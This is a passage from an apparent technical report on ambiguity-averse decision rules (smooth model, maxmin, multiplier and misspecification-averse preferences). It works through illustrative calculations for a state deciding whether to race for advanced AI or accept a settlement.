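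As θ grows without limit, only the list of priors matters, but at finite θ the weights can matter a great deal. Suppose the state puts only 0.1% of its weight on odds of 0.5 and the rest on odds just above 0.7, so that the average stays at 0.7. Under maxmin, the race is still worth 0.5. Under the smooth model, the state races unless θ exceeds about 69, and with a θ of 6.1 it values the race at almost exactly 0.7. So including a very unlikely prior makes little difference to a state with moderate ambiguity aversion under the smooth model, but it can reverse the state's choice under maxmin or alpha-maxmin.

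### Epstein's challenge to the separation

If φ describes the person and μ describes the situation, researchers could estimate someone's φ from bets on urns and use it to predict their choices elsewhere, including in a race for AI. Epstein (2010) argued in *A Paradox for the "Smooth Ambiguity" Model of Preference* that the model does not justify this.

Epstein's thought experiment uses two urns. The construction urn holds three balls, one labelled r and two labelled b or g in an unknown mix. Someone draws a ball from it, and the label determines what goes into the colour urn. If the label is r, the colour urn gets one red, one blue and one green ball. If it is b, the colour urn gets one red and two blue, and if it is g, one red and two green. Someone then draws a ball from the colour urn.

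People can bet on the colour or on the label. Anyone who makes Ellsberg's choices would rather bet on red than on blue, and would presumably rather bet on r than on b for the same reason. If anything, the label is more ambiguous, because the chance of drawing b could be zero, while the chance of drawing blue is at least 1/9 however the construction urn is filled.

Epstein, however, reads a bet on the label as a bet on which prior is right, because the label fixes the odds for the colours. Klibanoff and colleagues assume that people follow expected utility for such bets, so their model rules out Ellsberg's ambiguity-averse choices for bets on the label while allowing them for bets on the colour.

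In a variation, the construction urn holds 90 balls, 30 of them labelled r. In one scenario, people know nothing more. In another, they learn that at least 20 balls are labelled b and at least 20 are labelled g. Betting on b should be more attractive in the second scenario, because there is less ambiguity. But b and g are equally good bets within each scenario, and r is worth the same in both, so μ must give each label the same weight in both scenarios. The difference can then only be explained by changing φ, which the separation supposed would stay the same for a given person.

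Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012), in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, replied that Epstein had described the possible outcomes in too little detail. People learn about the composition of the construction urn, but no event in Epstein's set-up corresponds to that composition. They proposed treating each pair of a label and a colour as an outcome, and each possible composition of the construction urn as a prior. A bet on the label then becomes an ordinary bet, and the model allows ambiguity aversion about it.

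They worked this out for a construction urn with six balls, two of them labelled r, which has five possible compositions. Depending on the composition, the chance of drawing blue is 5/9, 4/9, 3/9, 2/9 or 1/9, and the chance of drawing b is 2/3, 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 or 0. Suppose the five compositions have equal weights and φ is exponential with θ = 6. A bet that pays a utility of 1 is then worth 0.333 on red or r, about 0.265 on blue and about 0.193 on b. The bet on b is more ambiguous than the bet on blue, as Epstein thought it should be. If people learn that there is at least one b and one g, they rule out the two extreme compositions. This changes only μ, and it raises the value of the bet on blue to about 0.310.

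Epstein had anticipated part of this reply, arguing that if the construction urn exists only in someone's mind, a modeller who can always redescribe bets on it as ordinary bets will never find evidence against the assumption about bets on priors. Klibanoff and colleagues answered that experimenters can test the assumption with physical urns, and that the model's predictions about ordinary bets are testable anyway.

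They also disagreed about what happens when someone announces the true weights. Epstein argued that μ would stay the same, so the person would still avoid the bet on blue even though every probability was now known. That looks like a mistake in combining probabilities. Klibanoff and colleagues argued that the announcement leaves only one possible composition, so all the weight in μ moves to it and the person follows expected utility.

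The reply shows that one φ can produce all the choices Epstein wanted. It also shows how much depends on what the modeller counts as a prior. A government might be unsure how far to trust each of its analysts, much as the bettors are unsure about the construction urn. It can treat each possible ranking of the analysts as a prior, but it then needs exact weights on the rankings. Anyone applying a θ from urn experiments to a real race must decide what counts as a prior in both settings, and the estimate may depend on that decision.

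### Is it worth splitting the bet?

Another of Epstein's thought experiments, about hedging, uses two urns, each with 50 red and blue balls in an unknown mix. People on opposite sides of the world fill them independently. Someone can bet on red from one urn or split the stake between red from the first and red from the second. Epstein suggested that splitting has no value, because a bet on one urn doesn't offset a bad mix in the other. Under maxmin, splitting also has no value, since both mixes could be as bad as possible.

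Epstein also thought an ambiguity-averse person should prefer a known half chance of winning to a stake split between red from the second urn and blue from the first, whose odds are unknown. He proved that no smooth model with a concave φ allows this preference if splitting the stake between the two reds is never worth anything.

Klibanoff and colleagues accepted the preference but rejected the claim about splitting. They argued that an ambiguity-averse person should value dividing a stake between independent ambiguities because it makes an extreme result less likely, much as diversifying does with independent risks. They cited an experiment by Cubitt, van de Kuilen and Mukerji that found an association between ambiguity aversion and a preference for splitting.

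The disagreement matters for a state with more than one route to advanced AI. Suppose half the benefit of winning depends on each of two research programmes, and each programme's odds are 0.5 or 0.9, equally weighted and independent. The value of racing becomes

0.7 − 2 × ln cosh(0.1θ) / θ

and the switching point doubles from about 6.1 to 12.2. Under maxmin the race is still worth 0.5, because both programmes might have the bad odds. Independence is doing the work here. If a single unknown, such as how much the rival has stolen, determines the odds for both programmes, splitting gains nothing under either rule.

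### Can an observer recover the weights?

The separation between μ and φ is useful to an observer only if choices reveal them. Bets on whether a race succeeds are not enough, as two more states illustrate. State C has θ = 6.1 and puts half its weight on odds of 0.5 and half on 0.9. State D has θ = 12.2 and puts a quarter on 0.5, half on 0.7 and a quarter on 0.9. Consider a bet that pays a utility of b if the race succeeds and 0 if it fails. Its value to each state is

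State C: 0.7b − ln cosh(0.2 × 6.1 × b) / 6.1

State D: 0.7b − 2 × ln cosh(0.1 × 12.2 × b) / 12.2

The two are equal for every b. State D is twice as averse to ambiguity as State C but perceives less of it, and no bet on the outcome of the race can distinguish them.

News can lead the two states to different choices. If both learn that odds of 0.5 are impossible, State C becomes certain that its odds are 0.9. State D now puts two-thirds of its weight on 0.7 and one-third on 0.9, an average of about 0.77. If each is then offered a settlement worth 0.8, State C races and State D settles.

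A bet on the odds would also distinguish them, since State C would pay nothing for a bet that the odds are 0.7. Klibanoff and colleagues' original theory assumes that an observer can see choices among such bets. Epstein pointed out that these choices are hard to observe because, outside a laboratory, people bet on outcomes rather than on which probabilities were right.

Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, showed how to recover both μ and φ from choices among ordinary bets. They require the priors to be identifiable, meaning that some fact would reveal which prior was right. Ellsberg's urn meets this condition because someone can open it and count the balls. A single race does not meet it if the only observable fact is who won, because a state could win with odds of either 0.5 or 0.9. Suppose instead that the state's odds fall steadily from 0.9 to 0.5 with the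 amount of its research that its rival has stolen, and that an investigation will later establish that amount. People could then bet on the findings.

Denti and Pomatto use Savage's sure-thing principle to identify which facts matter, so the observer doesn't need to know them in advance. An event satisfies the principle if, whenever two options pay the same when the event doesn't occur, a person's choice between them never depends on what that shared payoff is, and if the same holds with the event and its absence swapped. In Ellsberg's urn, drawing a red or black ball violates the principle, because adding a $100 prize for yellow to both bets reverses the choice between red and black. Denti and Pomatto proved that, apart from events of zero probability, the events that satisfy the principle are exactly those that would settle which prior is right.

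When betting on those events, the person behaves like an expected-utility maximiser, so the observer can use standard methods to work out the person's probabilities, which give μ, and the curvature of their preferences. The person's choices between lotteries with known odds reveal u, and comparing u with the curvature found from the bets gives φ.

If φ is linear, however, choices reveal only the average prior, because nothing else about μ affects them. The theorem also requires that μ give no single prior positive weight. The even spread from 0.5 to 0.9 meets this condition, but the weights of States C and D do not.

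Denti and Pomatto think their approach eases Epstein's original worry. In their theory, people still follow expected utility when betting on the events that would settle the odds, but people's own choices determine which events those are. Klibanoff and colleagues' theory fixed them in advance. The change makes the assumption less extreme, though people must still have definite probabilities for those events.

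This may be too demanding. Denti and Pomatto acknowledge that a policy maker facing a complex and unfamiliar problem, such as climate change, may have no idea which facts would resolve the ambiguity, and they suggest that maxmin may be less demanding in such cases. An AI race could easily be such a case. A government may be able to name some of the relevant facts, such as how much its rival has stolen or whether a research approach will keep working at larger scale, but not how likely each is. Any weights it chose would then be partly arbitrary, and in the running example, changing the weights while keeping the same average and worst case moved the switching point from 6.1 to more than 20.

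## Variational preferences: penalising odds that seem less plausible

Maxmin doesn't need the smooth model's weights, but it gives the most extreme prior in its set as much influence as the central estimate and ignores priors just outside it. Variational preferences consider every prior but assign larger penalties to less plausible ones. Choosing the penalties is generally as hard as choosing weights, but one widely used version needs only a best guess and a single number.

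### The cost of a prior

Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, gave the rule its general form:

V(f) = min { E[u(f) | P] + c(P) : P any prior }

The function c gives each prior a penalty in units of utility, which can be zero, positive or infinite. To value an option, the decision maker adds each prior's penalty to the option's expected utility under that prior, then takes the lowest total. A prior with a large penalty affects the choice only if the option's expected utility under it is so low that the total is still the lowest.

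Suppose a state's best estimate of its odds in the race is 0.7, which has no cost. Odds of 0.5 cost 0.08 and odds of 0.3 cost 0.35. Costs in between lie on straight lines, and the state rules out anything below 0.3 or above 0.7. The three totals are 0.70, 0.58 and 0.65, so the race is worth 0.58 and the state accepts a settlement worth 0.6. Odds of 0.3 would be worse for the race, but they are too implausible to decide the matter. If new intelligence made odds of 0.5 less plausible and raised their cost to 0.12, the race would be worth 0.62 and the state would race. (These figures, like the others calculated for the example below, are illustrative.)

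At least one prior must have a penalty of zero. The penalty function must also be convex, so that the penalty on a mixture of two priors is never more than the average of their penalties, taken with the same weights. Finally, it must meet a continuity condition that ensures a lowest total exists.

Maxmin is the special case in which c is zero for every prior inside the set C and infinite for every prior outside it. Priors inside C then keep their ordinary expected utilities, and no prior outside C can give the lowest total. With C running from 0.5 to 0.9, the race is worth 0.5, as before. If c is zero for a single prior and infinite for all others, the rule becomes expected utility. Between two decision makers with the same utility function, the one with lower values of c is more averse to ambiguity, because unfavourable priors influence the choice more.

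In *The Structure of Variational Preferences*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2014) set out the same conditions on preferences as for maxmin, except that certainty-independence is weaker. Gilboa and Schmeidler's version requires a preference to survive changes in both the constant mixed into the options and the proportions of the mixture. The weaker version requires it to survive only a change in the constant, with the proportions fixed. Adding the same utility to every outcome therefore still raises an option's value by that amount, but halving every utility need not halve the value, so the size of the stakes can affect the choice.

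The same paper shows that choices reveal the penalty function c completely if utility is unbounded. In the running example, utility lies between 0 and 1, and several penalty functions can produce identical choices. For example, the maxmin state with a range of 0.5 to 0.9 gives odds outside that range an infinite penalty. Suppose it instead gave odds p below 0.5 a penalty of 0.5 − p, and odds p above 0.9 a penalty of p − 0.9. For any p below 0.5, the race's total would then be p + (0.5 − p) = 0.5, which is the maxmin value. Every other option with utilities between 0 and 1 would also keep its value, so choices among these options can't show whether the state rules out odds of 0.3 or gives them a penalty of 0.2.

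### Multiplier preferences

Because the general rule leaves c so open, it has no switching point until someone chooses a particular cost function. The most influential choice comes from Hansen and Sargent (2001), in *Robust control and model uncertainty*. The decision maker has a best guess q, called the reference prior, but doesn't fully trust it. Other priors cost more the further they are from q:

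c(P) = λ × R(P ‖ q)

R is relative entropy, a measure of how far one prior is from another, and λ is the penalty weight. When λ is high, priors far from the reference prior carry a large penalty, so the decision maker mostly trusts the reference prior. Lowering λ shrinks the penalty even for distant priors and makes the decision maker more cautious. Economists often write λ as θ, but this report uses θ for the curvature in the smooth model.

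Relative entropy is

R(P ‖ q) = Σ P(s) × ln( P(s) / q(s) )

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes s. For each outcome, take the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under P and its probability under q, then average these logarithms using the probabilities in P. The result is zero if the two priors are the same and positive otherwise. With a reference probability of 0.7 for success, relative entropy is about 0.087 for odds of 0.5, 0.339 for odds of 0.3 and 1.204 for certain defeat.

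QuantEcon's *Risk and Model Uncertainty*, an online lecture, describes the minimum as the work of an "evil alter ego" who distorts the probabilities to make the option look bad, but incurs a penalty of λ times the relative entropy of P with respect to q. The alter ego cannot give a positive probability to something that q treats as impossible, because the relative entropy would then be infinite. A state whose reference prior makes victory certain therefore values the race at 1 however low its λ is. The rule protects against wrong probabilities for outcomes that the state has thought of, but not against outcomes it has excluded.

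### The switching point

For the race, the alter ego chooses p to minimise

p + λ × [ p ln(p / 0.7) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / 0.3) ]

The minimum multiplies the ratio of success to failure, which is 7 to 3 under the reference prior, by exp(−1/λ). Substituting this back gives the value of the race:

−λ ln( 0.7 exp(−1/λ) + 0.3 )

This equals the settlement's 0.6 when λ is about 1.15. A state settles if its λ is lower than that and races if it is higher. At that value, the state acts on a success chance of about 0.49 and adds a penalty of about 0.11.

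| λ | Success chance the state acts on | Penalty | Value of the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 0.700 | 0 | 0.700 |
| 5 | 0.656 | 0.022 | 0.678 |
| 2 | 0.586 | 0.058 | 0.644 |
| 1.15 | 0.494 | 0.106 | 0.600 |
| 0.59 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.500 |
| 0.25 | 0.041 | 0.250 | 0.291 |
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.120 |

As λ falls towards zero, the value of the race falls towards 0, the value of defeat. The penalty for treating defeat as certain is only 1.204 × λ, so a state that barely trusts its reference prior can treat defeat as nearly certain. Once λ is below about 0.59, the race is worth less than the 0.5 it is worth under maxmin with a range of 0.5 to 0.9. This can happen because maxmin ignores probabilities outside the range, while multiplier preferences have no range. Delta does not appear in the formula, so a state that sees wider ambiguity can express this only by lowering λ. λ then reflects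 both how much ambiguity the state sees and how averse it is to ambiguity, which the smooth model was meant to separate.

The alter ego's choice depends on the option, so the success chance of 0.49 is not the state's belief about the race. Someone who inferred the state's beliefs from its caution about racing would get them badly wrong. If the same state, with λ = 1.15, considered a bet that pays 1 if the race fails, it would act as though the race had about an 85% chance of success, and would value the bet at 0.22 instead of 0.30.

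Hansen and Sargent also studied constraint preferences, which replace the penalty with a limit. The decision maker considers only priors whose relative entropy is below some bound, and judges each option by the worst of them. This is maxmin with those priors as the set C. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) relates the two approaches through games against a malevolent opponent. With a bound of 0.087, the set in the example runs from 0.5 to about 0.88, almost the range used so far.

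A constraint and a penalty can lead to the same feared odds but different choices. With a bound of 0.092, the worst odds a constrained state allows are about 0.49, and a multiplier state with λ = 1.15 acts on the same odds. The constrained state values the race at 0.49, but the multiplier state adds the penalty back and values it at 0.60. If offered a settlement worth 0.55, the constrained state would settle and the multiplier state would race.

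*Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) considers the Gini index as well as relative entropy. This distance depends on squared differences between the priors. For a single reference prior and moderate distortions, it makes an option worth its expected utility minus its variance divided by 2λ. The race is then worth 0.7 − 0.21 / (2λ), and the switching point is λ = 1.05. At that point the state would act on odds of 0.5 and add a penalty of 0.1. The two distances give nearly the same result here, so the choice between them matters much less than the value of λ.

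### How much distrust is reasonable?

In macroeconomics, researchers use data to limit λ. In *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, Anderson, Hansen and Sargent use a statistical theory of detection to work out how much error a decision maker should fear, given the historical record. Fearing a model is excessive if the record would easily show it to be wrong. The usual measure is the detection error probability, the chance that someone comparing two models with the available data would pick the wrong one. In *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, Hansen and Sargent use it to keep the amount of caution empirically plausible.

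Suppose a government thought odds of 0.7 and 0.49 equally likely, and then saw the result of one earlier race under the same conditions. Its best guess would be 0.7 if that race succeeded and 0.49 if it failed, and it would be wrong about 40% of the time, compared with 50% if it had seen no race. More races would add evidence slowly. The relative entropy at the switching point, about 0.092, is the average amount that each race fought at the lower odds adds to the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio in their favour. At that rate, it would typically take about 33 races for the evidence to favour the lower odds by 20 to 1.

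No such record exists for advanced AI, so detection theory can't show that a λ of 1.15, or one far lower, reflects excessive distrust. It also gives no reason to choose one value over another.

### Distrust of the odds or aversion to risk?

Maccheroni and colleagues doubted that any condition on choices would single out relative entropy from other costs, and regarded it mainly as an analytically convenient choice. Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, later found that Savage's sure-thing principle does so. Under this principle, payoffs that two options share never affect the choice between them. Adding it for every event, along with a further continuity condition, to the conditions for variational preferences gives multiplier preferences and no others. The theorem needs at least three separate events that matter to the decision maker. Success and failure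 are only two, but dividing failure into a safe defeat and a catastrophe would meet the requirement.

In the proof, the exponential comes from combining two requirements. Under the sure-thing principle, the decision maker averages some increasing function φ of utility, using a single set of probabilities. The conditions for variational preferences also require that adding the same utility to every outcome leave the ranking unchanged. As in the smooth model, φ must then be linear or exponential. Multiplier preferences are therefore exactly the overlap between variational preferences and second-order expected utility, a family of rules that average a transformed utility in this way.

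The popular choices in Ellsberg's three-colour urn violate the sure-thing principle, so by this result multiplier preferences can't reproduce them if all three colours count as events without objective odds. For example, a decision maker whose reference prior gives each colour a third is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black.

Multiplier preferences do fit another of Ellsberg's examples, in which one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls and a second holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Most people would rather bet on the first. Strzalecki treats the draw from the first urn as a lottery with objective odds, to which no penalty applies, and the draw from the second as an uncertain event. For a bet that yields a utility of 1 if won and 0 if lost, someone with λ = 1.15 and a reference probability of one half would value the first urn at 0.5 and the second at about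 0.39.

Without objective odds for comparison, the distinction disappears. Multiplier preferences rank options by

−λ ln E[ exp(−u(f)/λ) | q ]

Ordinary expected utility gives the same ranking if the decision maker fully trusts q and has the utility function −exp(−u/λ), which is more concave than u. Strzalecki's 2008 draft of *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* illustrates this with two people. One has utility −exp(−x) for an amount x and no doubts about the probabilities. The other has utility x and λ = 1. The first seems averse to risk and the second to ambiguity, but they make the same choices whenever the odds are subjective.

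The same relabelling works in the running example. Applying the concave utility with λ = 1.15, and rescaling it to keep defeat at 0 and victory at 1, raises the settlement's utility from 0.6 to about 0.7. A state that values the settlement at 0.6 and distrusts its odds of 0.7 is therefore indifferent between racing and settling, and so is a state that values the settlement at 0.7 and fully trusts those odds. With λ = 0.5, the relabelled settlement is worth about 0.81, so a state that trusts its odds would race only if its chance of success were above about 81%.

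The two descriptions imply different responses to better intelligence. Suppose λ is 0.5 and an investigation proves that the odds are 0.7. If the state had settled out of distrust, it now follows expected utility, finds that 0.7 exceeds 0.6 and races. If it had settled because it was averse to risk, the investigation confirms what it already believed, and it still settles. An adviser who knows only that the state settled can't predict whether it will now race.

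Lotteries with known odds can separate the two. Suppose the state would be indifferent between the settlement and a lottery with a known 60% chance of victory, which sets the settlement's utility at 0.6. Any further reluctance to race at subjective odds of 0.7 then reflects distrust of those odds. Strzalecki shows that an experimenter can do the same with Ellsberg's two urns. The experimenter infers the curvature of u from the sure amount a person would accept in place of a bet on the known urn, and λ from the lower amount they would accept for the unknown urn. Nobody can offer a government a lottery over world leadership, although its officials could consider one hypothetically. Until they do, it is hard to attribute the government's caution to ambiguity aversion in particular.

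Because of their exponential form, multiplier preferences give the same value as a smooth model with θ = 1/λ whose only priors are certain victory, weighted 0.7, and certain defeat, weighted 0.3. At the switching point, θ is about 0.87, far below the 6.1 needed when the priors were 0.5 and 0.9. A much milder aversion is enough to make the state settle here because it treats all its uncertainty about who will win as ambiguity. In the earlier case, it treated the chance of defeat that remained under either prior as ordinary risk.

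### When every model may be wrong

Multiplier preferences start from one reference prior, but a government usually has several estimates and may suspect that none is right. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) follows earlier work in adding a third kind of uncertainty, misspecification, to risk and ambiguity. Under misspecification, the decision maker fears that the correct probabilities are not among those they have considered.

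This fear is reasonable in an AI race. Analysts who forecast its outcome from computing power could all be wrong if a new algorithm made computing power less decisive. The range of their estimates would show how much they disagree, but not how far they might all be from the truth.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues extend multiplier preferences to this case. The decision maker starts with a set Q of structured models, meaning probabilities backed by evidence or theory. They also consider every other prior, at a cost that depends on its distance from the nearest structured model:

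V(f) = min { E[u(f) | P] + λ × min { R(P ‖ q) : q in Q } : P any prior }

The priors outside Q have no evidence behind them and serve only as what the paper calls a "protective belt" against error. The calculation applies the multiplier formula to each model in Q and takes the lowest result. If λ is infinite, the priors outside Q are excluded and the rule becomes maxmin over Q.

With a range of 0.5 to 0.9 and λ = 1.15, the lowest result comes from the model with odds of 0.5:

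−1.15 × ln( 0.5 exp(−1/1.15) + 0.5 ) ≈ 0.39

The state acts on a success chance of about 0.30, well below the bottom of its range, and adds a penalty of about 0.10. The next table shows the effect for several ranges centred on 0.7.

| Delta | Range for p | Maxmin value | Value with λ = 1.15 | Switching point for λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 only | 0.70 | 0.60 | 1.15 |
| 0.05 | 0.65 to 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 2.4 |
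| 0.10 | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.49 | none: settles at any finite λ |
| 0.20 | 0.50 to 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.39 | none: always settles |

In the narrow range from 0.65 to 0.75, even the worst odds favour racing, so no amount of ambiguity aversion could justify settling under maxmin, alpha-maxmin or the smooth model. But a state that fears misspecification settles if its λ is below about 2.4, although racing is the better choice under every one of its models.

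Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call a decision maker neutral towards misspecification if they always follow their models when the models agree. They proved that, within their framework, only maxmin has this property. Someone who fears misspecification may still follow unanimous models in simpler choices. With relative entropy as the distance, if one event is more likely than another under every model, the decision maker will always bet on the more likely event for the same prize. The state with the narrow range would therefore rather bet on success than on failure, since success has a probability above one half under all its models, but it doesn't trust those models enough to give up a settlement worth 0.6.

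Overruling models that all agree is defensible if they share assumptions that could fail together, as forecasts based on computing power do. But the decision to overrule them depends on λ, which no record of past races can determine. A government could use a low λ to justify rejecting almost any analysis it disliked.

The axioms behind the rule also favour the settlement. They begin with an incomplete ranking, in which one option ranks at or above another only if it does at least as well under the multiplier formula for every structured model. Choices must be consistent with this ranking. If an uncertain option does not rank at or above a sure one, the decision maker chooses the sure one. With λ = 1.15, the race is worth 0.39 if the reference odds are 0.5 and about 0.85 if they are 0.9. The ranking therefore does not order the race and the settlement, and the state settles by default. This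 makes sense if the settlement is as certain as the example assumes. If a rival might cheat, the settlement is uncertain too, and the default no longer favours it. Formenti applies the same kind of preferences to repeated games in which players treat their beliefs about opponents as approximations, and this approach could also cover doubts about a rival's conduct.

*Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (Andrews, Li and Shang, 2026), a recent statistics paper, introduces a constrained multiplier rule that limits how far distrust can go. The rule penalises priors by their relative entropy but excludes any that contradict the parts of a model that the researcher trusts. Suppose a state has a reference probability of 0.7 and is sure that its odds are at least 0.5. The switching point is still about 1.15, but as λ approaches zero the value of the race now falls only to 0.5, instead of to 0. With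 λ = 0.5, the race is worth 0.54, compared with 0.46 without the floor, so the floor would change the state's choice from settling to racing if the settlement were worth 0.5. A state can use a floor only if it trusts its worst estimate of its odds.

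## Where the rules give different verdicts

The running example has mostly used a settlement worth 0.6, a value at which the rules can disagree. To show when the choice of rule matters, the table compares five rules at three settlement values. The state's chance of winning a race still lies between 0.5 and 0.9. Expected utility and the smooth model put half the weight on each end of that range, and multiplier preferences start from a reference prior of 0.7. The calculations are illustrative.

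| Rule | Possible values of racing | Settlement worth 0.4 | Settlement worth 0.6 | Settlement worth 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.7 | race | race | settle |
| Maxmin | 0.5 | race | settle | settle |
| Alpha-maxmin | 0.5 to 0.9 | race | settle if α is above 0.75 | race if α is below 0.375 |
| Smooth, θ of 0 or more | 0.5 to 0.7 | race | settle if θ is above 6.1 | settle |
| Multiplier | 0 to 0.7 | settle if λ is below 0.38 | settle if λ is below 1.15 | settle |

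At 0.6, three of the five rules allow either choice, so an observer needs to know the state's parameter as well as its rule. At 0.4, only multiplier preferences can justify settling, and only with a very low λ. At the switching point of 0.38, the state acts on a success chance of about 0.15, far below the bottom of its range. At 0.75, only an optimist races. (The table leaves out smooth states that like ambiguity, which can also race at 0.75.)

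Expected utility, maxmin, alpha-maxmin and the smooth model all calculate the value of racing from its expected utilities under the priors, and the result always lies between the lowest of these, 0.5, and the highest, 0.9. Under all four rules, the state therefore races when the settlement is worth less than 0.5 and settles when it is worth more than 0.9. If the state is neutral toward ambiguity or averse to it, racing is worth at most 0.7, so the rules can give different verdicts only when the settlement is worth between 0.5 and 0.7.

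Multiplier preferences can give the race a value below the range because they include odds that no adviser has proposed. The extension for a state that fears all its models are wrong can do the same. With λ at 1.15, it gives the race a value of just under 0.4, so the state would accept even the worst settlement in the table.

When the settlement is worth between 0.5 and 0.9, whether racing beats it also depends on the prior. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) describes Truman Bewley's approach, which ranks one option above another only if it does better under every prior. This approach ranks racing above a settlement worth 0.4, but doesn't rank it against one worth 0.6 or 0.75. When options can't be ranked, Bewley suggests keeping the status quo until an option appears that is better under every prior. A state already racing would therefore continue, and one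 that had already settled would stay in the settlement, even if both had the same odds and goals. Gilboa and Marinacci think this may describe organisations fairly well, though they note that many people consider it less than rational.

### When the stakes grow tenfold

If every outcome becomes ten times as valuable, victory is worth 10, the settlement 6 and defeat still 0. Racing is then worth 7 under expected utility and 5 under maxmin, so expected utility still favours racing and maxmin still favours settling. Under alpha-maxmin, the values of racing and settling also both rise tenfold, so the switching point stays at 0.75.

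The smooth model with an exponential φ behaves differently. The race is now worth

7 − ln cosh(2θ) / θ = 10 × [ 0.7 − ln cosh(0.2 × 10θ) / (10θ) ]

The expression in square brackets is the original formula with 10θ in place of θ. Multiplying the stakes by ten therefore has the same effect as multiplying θ by ten, and the switching point falls from about 6.1 to about 0.61. For multiplier preferences, the race is worth

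−λ ln( 0.7 exp(−10/λ) + 0.3 )

which is ten times the original formula with λ/10 in place of λ. The switching point rises from about 1.15 to about 11.5.

None of this applies when only the units of utility change. Utility has no natural unit, so multiplying every utility by ten and dividing θ by ten describes the same state. The stakes grow in a real sense when they grow relative to something else the state cares about, such as a trade dispute, while its θ or λ stays the same.

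The next table follows three states that are indifferent between racing and settling at the original stakes. It gives the value of racing as a share of the value of victory. Settling is always worth 0.6 of the value of victory.

| Stakes | α = 0.75 | θ = 6.1 | λ = 1.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Original | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Tenfold | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Hundredfold | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

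When the stakes are small, the exponential smooth state and the multiplier state both behave almost like expected-utility maximizers. As the stakes grow, the exponential smooth state behaves more and more like a maxmin state. The multiplier state goes much further and values the race almost as if defeat were certain, because the penalty for treating defeat as certain stays at about 1.2 × λ while the potential loss keeps growing.

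This makes it risky to apply a parameter measured in one setting to another. Someone who measured θ in bets on €30 and applied it unchanged to a race for advanced AI would conclude that virtually any ambiguity-averse state follows maxmin. If they did the same with λ, they would conclude that the state should accept almost any settlement better than defeat. Both conclusions would come from the exponential form rather than from evidence about how governments behave.

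Xue (2012), in *Three representations of preferences with decreasing absolute uncertainty aversion*, shows that multiplier preferences are equivalent to taking the worst case over all priors within some distance of the reference prior, where the distance depends on the option. In the example, a state with λ = 1.15 values the race as if the odds could be as low as 0.60 at the original stakes and 0.14 at the tenfold stakes, even though it has the same information about the race in both cases.

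There is a case for letting the stakes affect how people rank options. Certainty-independence, the condition behind maxmin and alpha-maxmin, implies that people rank two uncertain options the same way even when both are diluted almost completely with a sure outcome. Gilboa and Marinacci point out that the diluted options carry hardly any uncertainty, so a person could reasonably rank them differently from the originals. This supports some such sensitivity, but not the particular rate at which caution rises with the stakes in the exponential form.

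A more powerful technology may also not multiply the stakes. In Drexler's calculations, utility is the logarithm of a party's resources. If the loser keeps a tenth of the total, raising growth from a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to the utility of each outcome: victory, settlement and defeat. Adding the same amount to every outcome doesn't change the choice under alpha-maxmin, the exponential smooth model or multiplier preferences. Multiplying the utilities would suit a state that thinks the same outcomes will affect ten times as many people or last ten times as long.

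### Power functions and the choice of zero

A smooth state can avoid the effect of scaling if φ is a power function:

φ(x) = x^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

A larger γ means more ambiguity aversion. At γ = 1, the logarithm replaces the formula. With equal weights on odds of 0.5 and 0.9, the state is indifferent between racing and a settlement worth 0.6 when γ is about 3.9. This switching point stays the same if the stakes grow tenfold, because with a power function the choice depends on the ratios between expected utilities, which don't change.

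But the choice now depends on where the utility scale starts. Suppose an analyst gives defeat a utility of 1 instead of 0, victory 2 and the settlement 1.6. The differences between the outcomes don't change, and neither do the choices under the other rules. With the power function, however, the switching point rises from about 3.9 to about 10. A state with γ = 5 would value the race at 0.58 on the first scale and settle, because the settlement is worth 0.6, but on the second scale it would value the race at 1.64 and choose it over the settlement at 1.6.

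Zero utility therefore has to correspond to a specific outcome. Defeat is a natural choice if nothing worse can happen. But a catastrophe may be much worse than an ordinary defeat, and a power function with γ above 1 doesn't work for expected utilities of zero or less. One could instead set zero at the worst imaginable catastrophe. The gap between that catastrophe and an ordinary defeat would then help determine how averse the state is to ambiguity about winning, even if the race carried no risk of catastrophe.

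A decision maker has constant absolute ambiguity aversion if adding the same utility to every outcome of an option always raises the option's value by that amount. They have constant relative ambiguity aversion if multiplying every utility by the same positive number always multiplies the value by that number. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2019) explain in *Ambiguity Aversion and Wealth Effects* that alpha-maxmin has both properties, and that variational preferences, which include multiplier preferences, have constant absolute ambiguity aversion.

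| Rule | Same utility added to every outcome | Every utility multiplied by the same number above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, maxmin, alpha-maxmin | no effect on the choice | no effect on the choice |
| Smooth, exponential φ | no effect on the choice | makes settling more attractive |
| Multiplier | no effect on the choice | makes settling more attractive |
| Smooth, power φ | makes racing more attractive | no effect on the choice |

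The smooth model is unaffected by both scaling and shifting only if φ is linear, which makes the state neutral to ambiguity. If the state is ambiguity-averse, scaling, shifting or both must therefore have an effect.

### What people do in the laboratory

Xue gives an example in which constant absolute aversion seems too rigid. An urn holds 100 balls, of which 33 are red and 67 are black or yellow in an unknown mix. A bet pays $100 if its colour is drawn, on top of a guaranteed amount. Someone might prefer red when the guaranteed amount is zero but black when it is $10,000, because black's chance of winning is slightly higher on average and not knowing the exact chance matters less to them with the larger guarantee. If utility is proportional to money, constant absolute aversion rules out this switch.

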